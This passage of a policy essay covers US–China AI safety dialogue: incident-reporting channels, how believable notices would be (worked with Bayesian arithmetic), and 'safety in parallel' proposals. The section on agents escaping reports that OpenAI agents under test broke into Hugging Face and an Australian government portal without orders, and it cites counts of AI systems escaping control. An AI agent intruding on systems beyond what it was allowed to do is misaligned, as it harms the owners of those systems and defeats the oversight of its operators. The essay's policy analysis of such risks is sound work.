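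The two governments' expectations are better documented. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would go further than a hotline because it would be the first known case of the two governments sharing methods for making AI safer. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) similarly wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

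Chinese negotiators seem to have put more weight on definitions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, drew on conversations with people close to the talks. It proposed that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. The commentary also called for more countries to have a voice in AI governance, which is close to what Kratsios had ruled out.

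### Telling a rival that an AI agent has escaped

In July 2026, during a test, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. Nobody had ordered these intrusions. After that summer, governments could no longer treat loss of control as a hypothetical problem for laboratories to study, because AI agents being tested by an American company might break into a foreign government's computers.

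If AI agents accidentally entered a rival's sensitive infrastructure, the rival would have difficulty telling the accident from an attack. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how Washington or Beijing could reassure the other in that case. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents dealt with a similar worry about stray missiles, but a launch is easier to report than an intrusion because a government knows when it has launched a missile.

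A notice also has to be believable. A government that had ordered a break-in could blame a runaway agent, and the existence of a channel would give it a convenient place to do so. Suppose China discovers an intrusion from an American laboratory and thinks that an accident and an attack are equally likely. It expects the United States to send a notice after 80 per cent of accidents, and a false one after 40 per cent of attacks. If a notice arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an accident is

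$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.67$$

That is not very reassuring, but the notice is much stronger evidence of an accident if it lists the machines that the agents entered, so that China can shut the agents out. An attacker would rarely reveal this. If attackers did so after only 4 per cent of attacks, such a notice would raise the chance that the intrusion was an accident to about 95 per cent. A useful notice therefore has to include something that would set back a real attacker, which an apology alone would barely do.

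Silence would also become evidence. With the original numbers, the chance that an intrusion was an accident falls to 25 per cent if no notice arrives:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.25$$

This is dangerous if the company responsible does not yet know what its agents have done. According to OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing for a week, and Beijing might have taken the silence as a sign of guilt. Better monitoring inside the laboratories would do more to prevent this than a faster communication link between the two capitals.

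Governments also depend on the companies to report what they find. In *中美AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, an opinion article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, Li and Hedlin argue that this is the more urgent problem. Some American states require AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, but no federal law explicitly does, and bills that would change this have stalled in Congress. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, companies promised to find and fix safety problems but accepted no duty to notify a regulator and no deadline. The United States never had this problem with nuclear weapons, because the government owned the warheads and the military had to report accidents up its own chain of command.

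China may have an advantage here because its AI regulations include reporting duties, but Li and Hedlin think the leading companies in both countries don't provide the information a channel would need.

A reporting rule would also need a threshold. According to Huxiu, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control by August, including 306 in July, about ten a day. Many were presumably minor. If the two governments reported every case, officials might miss a serious one. Reporting only threats to national security would discourage early warnings, because a government would have to admit to a serious failure each time it used the channel. A workable rule might depend on whose computers an agent had entered, since a company can often find that out before anyone knows how serious the intrusion was.

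The incidents are a stronger argument for telling a rival about failures than for sharing technology. A notice helps the rival protect its computers without teaching its engineers how to build an agent. But the sender would have to disclose that its safeguards had failed, perhaps before repairing them.

### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He expects each country to reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. Exchanges between them would be limited. Officials could discuss new threats and ways to test AI for dangerous abilities, such as helping to create a pathogen or evading an operator's control, while researchers outside government could discuss less sensitive subjects. Sheehan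 would welcome a binding agreement, but his proposal doesn't depend on one.

This resembles the American approach to locks on Soviet nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, except that Sheehan expects the United States to learn too. China requires registration and testing for some AI models, and has rules for labelling AI-generated content and for companion chatbots. Sheehan thinks American regulators could study how these rules work, though he does not want Washington to copy the censorship they also serve.

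Sheehan accepts that some safety methods also make a model more capable. If a technique made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Whether they should depends on what they fear. Let $A$ be the harm the United States expects from accidents involving Chinese AI, and $D$ the harm it expects from deliberate Chinese use. If deliberate harm grows in proportion to capability, sharing the technique helps the United States when

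$$0.25A > 0.02D$$

so $D$ must be less than 12.5 times $A$. If the technique instead made the model 10 per cent more capable, $D$ would have to be less than 2.5 times $A$. An official who worries mostly about a Chinese cyberattack and one who worries mostly about runaway agents could accept the same technical assessment and still disagree about sharing. Greater use could also offset the benefit. By the break-even formula for readiness, a rival would cancel a 25 per cent fall in risk by using the model a third more often.

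Sheehan argues that the talks do not require trust. An American cannot verify a Chinese official's claim to take a risk seriously, but detailed questions may show whether the official's colleagues have thought about it. This is plausible, because American and Russian weapons engineers learned a lot about each other's concerns in the same way. But a government can understand a danger and still accept it, and Sheehan concedes that a good discussion does not guarantee action.

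### American objections

RAND's concern that exchange would leak capability applies most to the testing practices Bessent wanted to discuss. Sheehan replies that the talks can turn to broader approaches to testing if officials find technical detail too risky. That would protect secrets but teach less, particularly to engineers who already know the general principles from published research.

Other critics worry more about what Beijing gains from the meetings than about secrets. They fear China could use them to present itself as a responsible power, win support for its own international institutions or ask for better chips in return for safety promises. Sheehan shares the last concern and would leave the talks if Chinese officials used them to bargain, because he thinks a government that does safety work only as a concession would do it badly.

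Chips matter to Beijing's approach. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's unusual hospitality in Shenzhen as an attempt to prevent tighter American restrictions. So far the dialogue does not seem to have eased them. The US Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November, three days before the summit, and Bessent said afterwards that the H200, an Nvidia processor below the company's best, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

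Some Americans want much more than an exchange, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. An agreement with China along those lines would in effect be an arms limit, and Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives the president more freedom to approve talks.

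### Chinese suspicions

Some Chinese analysts suspect that Washington talks about safety to slow China down, and American officials have given them some reason to think so. In the interview where he described the military understanding, Bessent also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against them. If China reported a serious failure in one of its models, American officials could cite the report to justify more export controls.

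The suspicion is stronger because many in China think it has nearly caught up. Huxiu cites a Stanford comparison from 2026 in which users rated the best American chatbot 39 points above the best Chinese one. Under the rating system used, a model with that lead should win about

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-39/400}} \approx 56\%$$

of direct comparisons. This shows which answers users prefer, not which country has the most capable military or research systems, and by September American models held the top six places. But a government that believes it is close behind has an obvious reason to distrust a rival who suggests going more carefully.

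Pakistan's generals feared that American help would let Washington find or disable their weapons, but they could build their own locks. China can likewise write its own AI tests. Its concern about the incident channel is harder to solve with engineering, because it is about who decides that a Chinese model is a threat. An agreed definition of such a threat would help more than any technical assurance.

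China insists on equal treatment in incident reporting, much as Russia demanded reciprocal site visits in the 1990s. China's demand is easier to meet, because the two governments could exchange reports under the same rule without visiting each other's sites.

Countries that received help with nuclear safety had less reason to fear being held back. Fences and locks did not stop Pakistan from building more warheads, whereas a promise to test every AI model before release could delay a Chinese company while an American competitor moved ahead. American companies could make the same complaint about China. Talks about testing would be less threatening to both countries if they covered how to run a test and left each government to decide when a company must delay a release.

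The new dialogue also began under an accusation of theft, like the one that ended Chinese weapons scientists' contacts with American laboratories in 1999. On 8 September 2026, according to Huxiu, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. China responded publicly, and its negotiators still came to New York twelve days later. They were trade officials who also had tariffs and chips to discuss, so their attendance does not show that Chinese AI engineers would be as willing to meet American ones.
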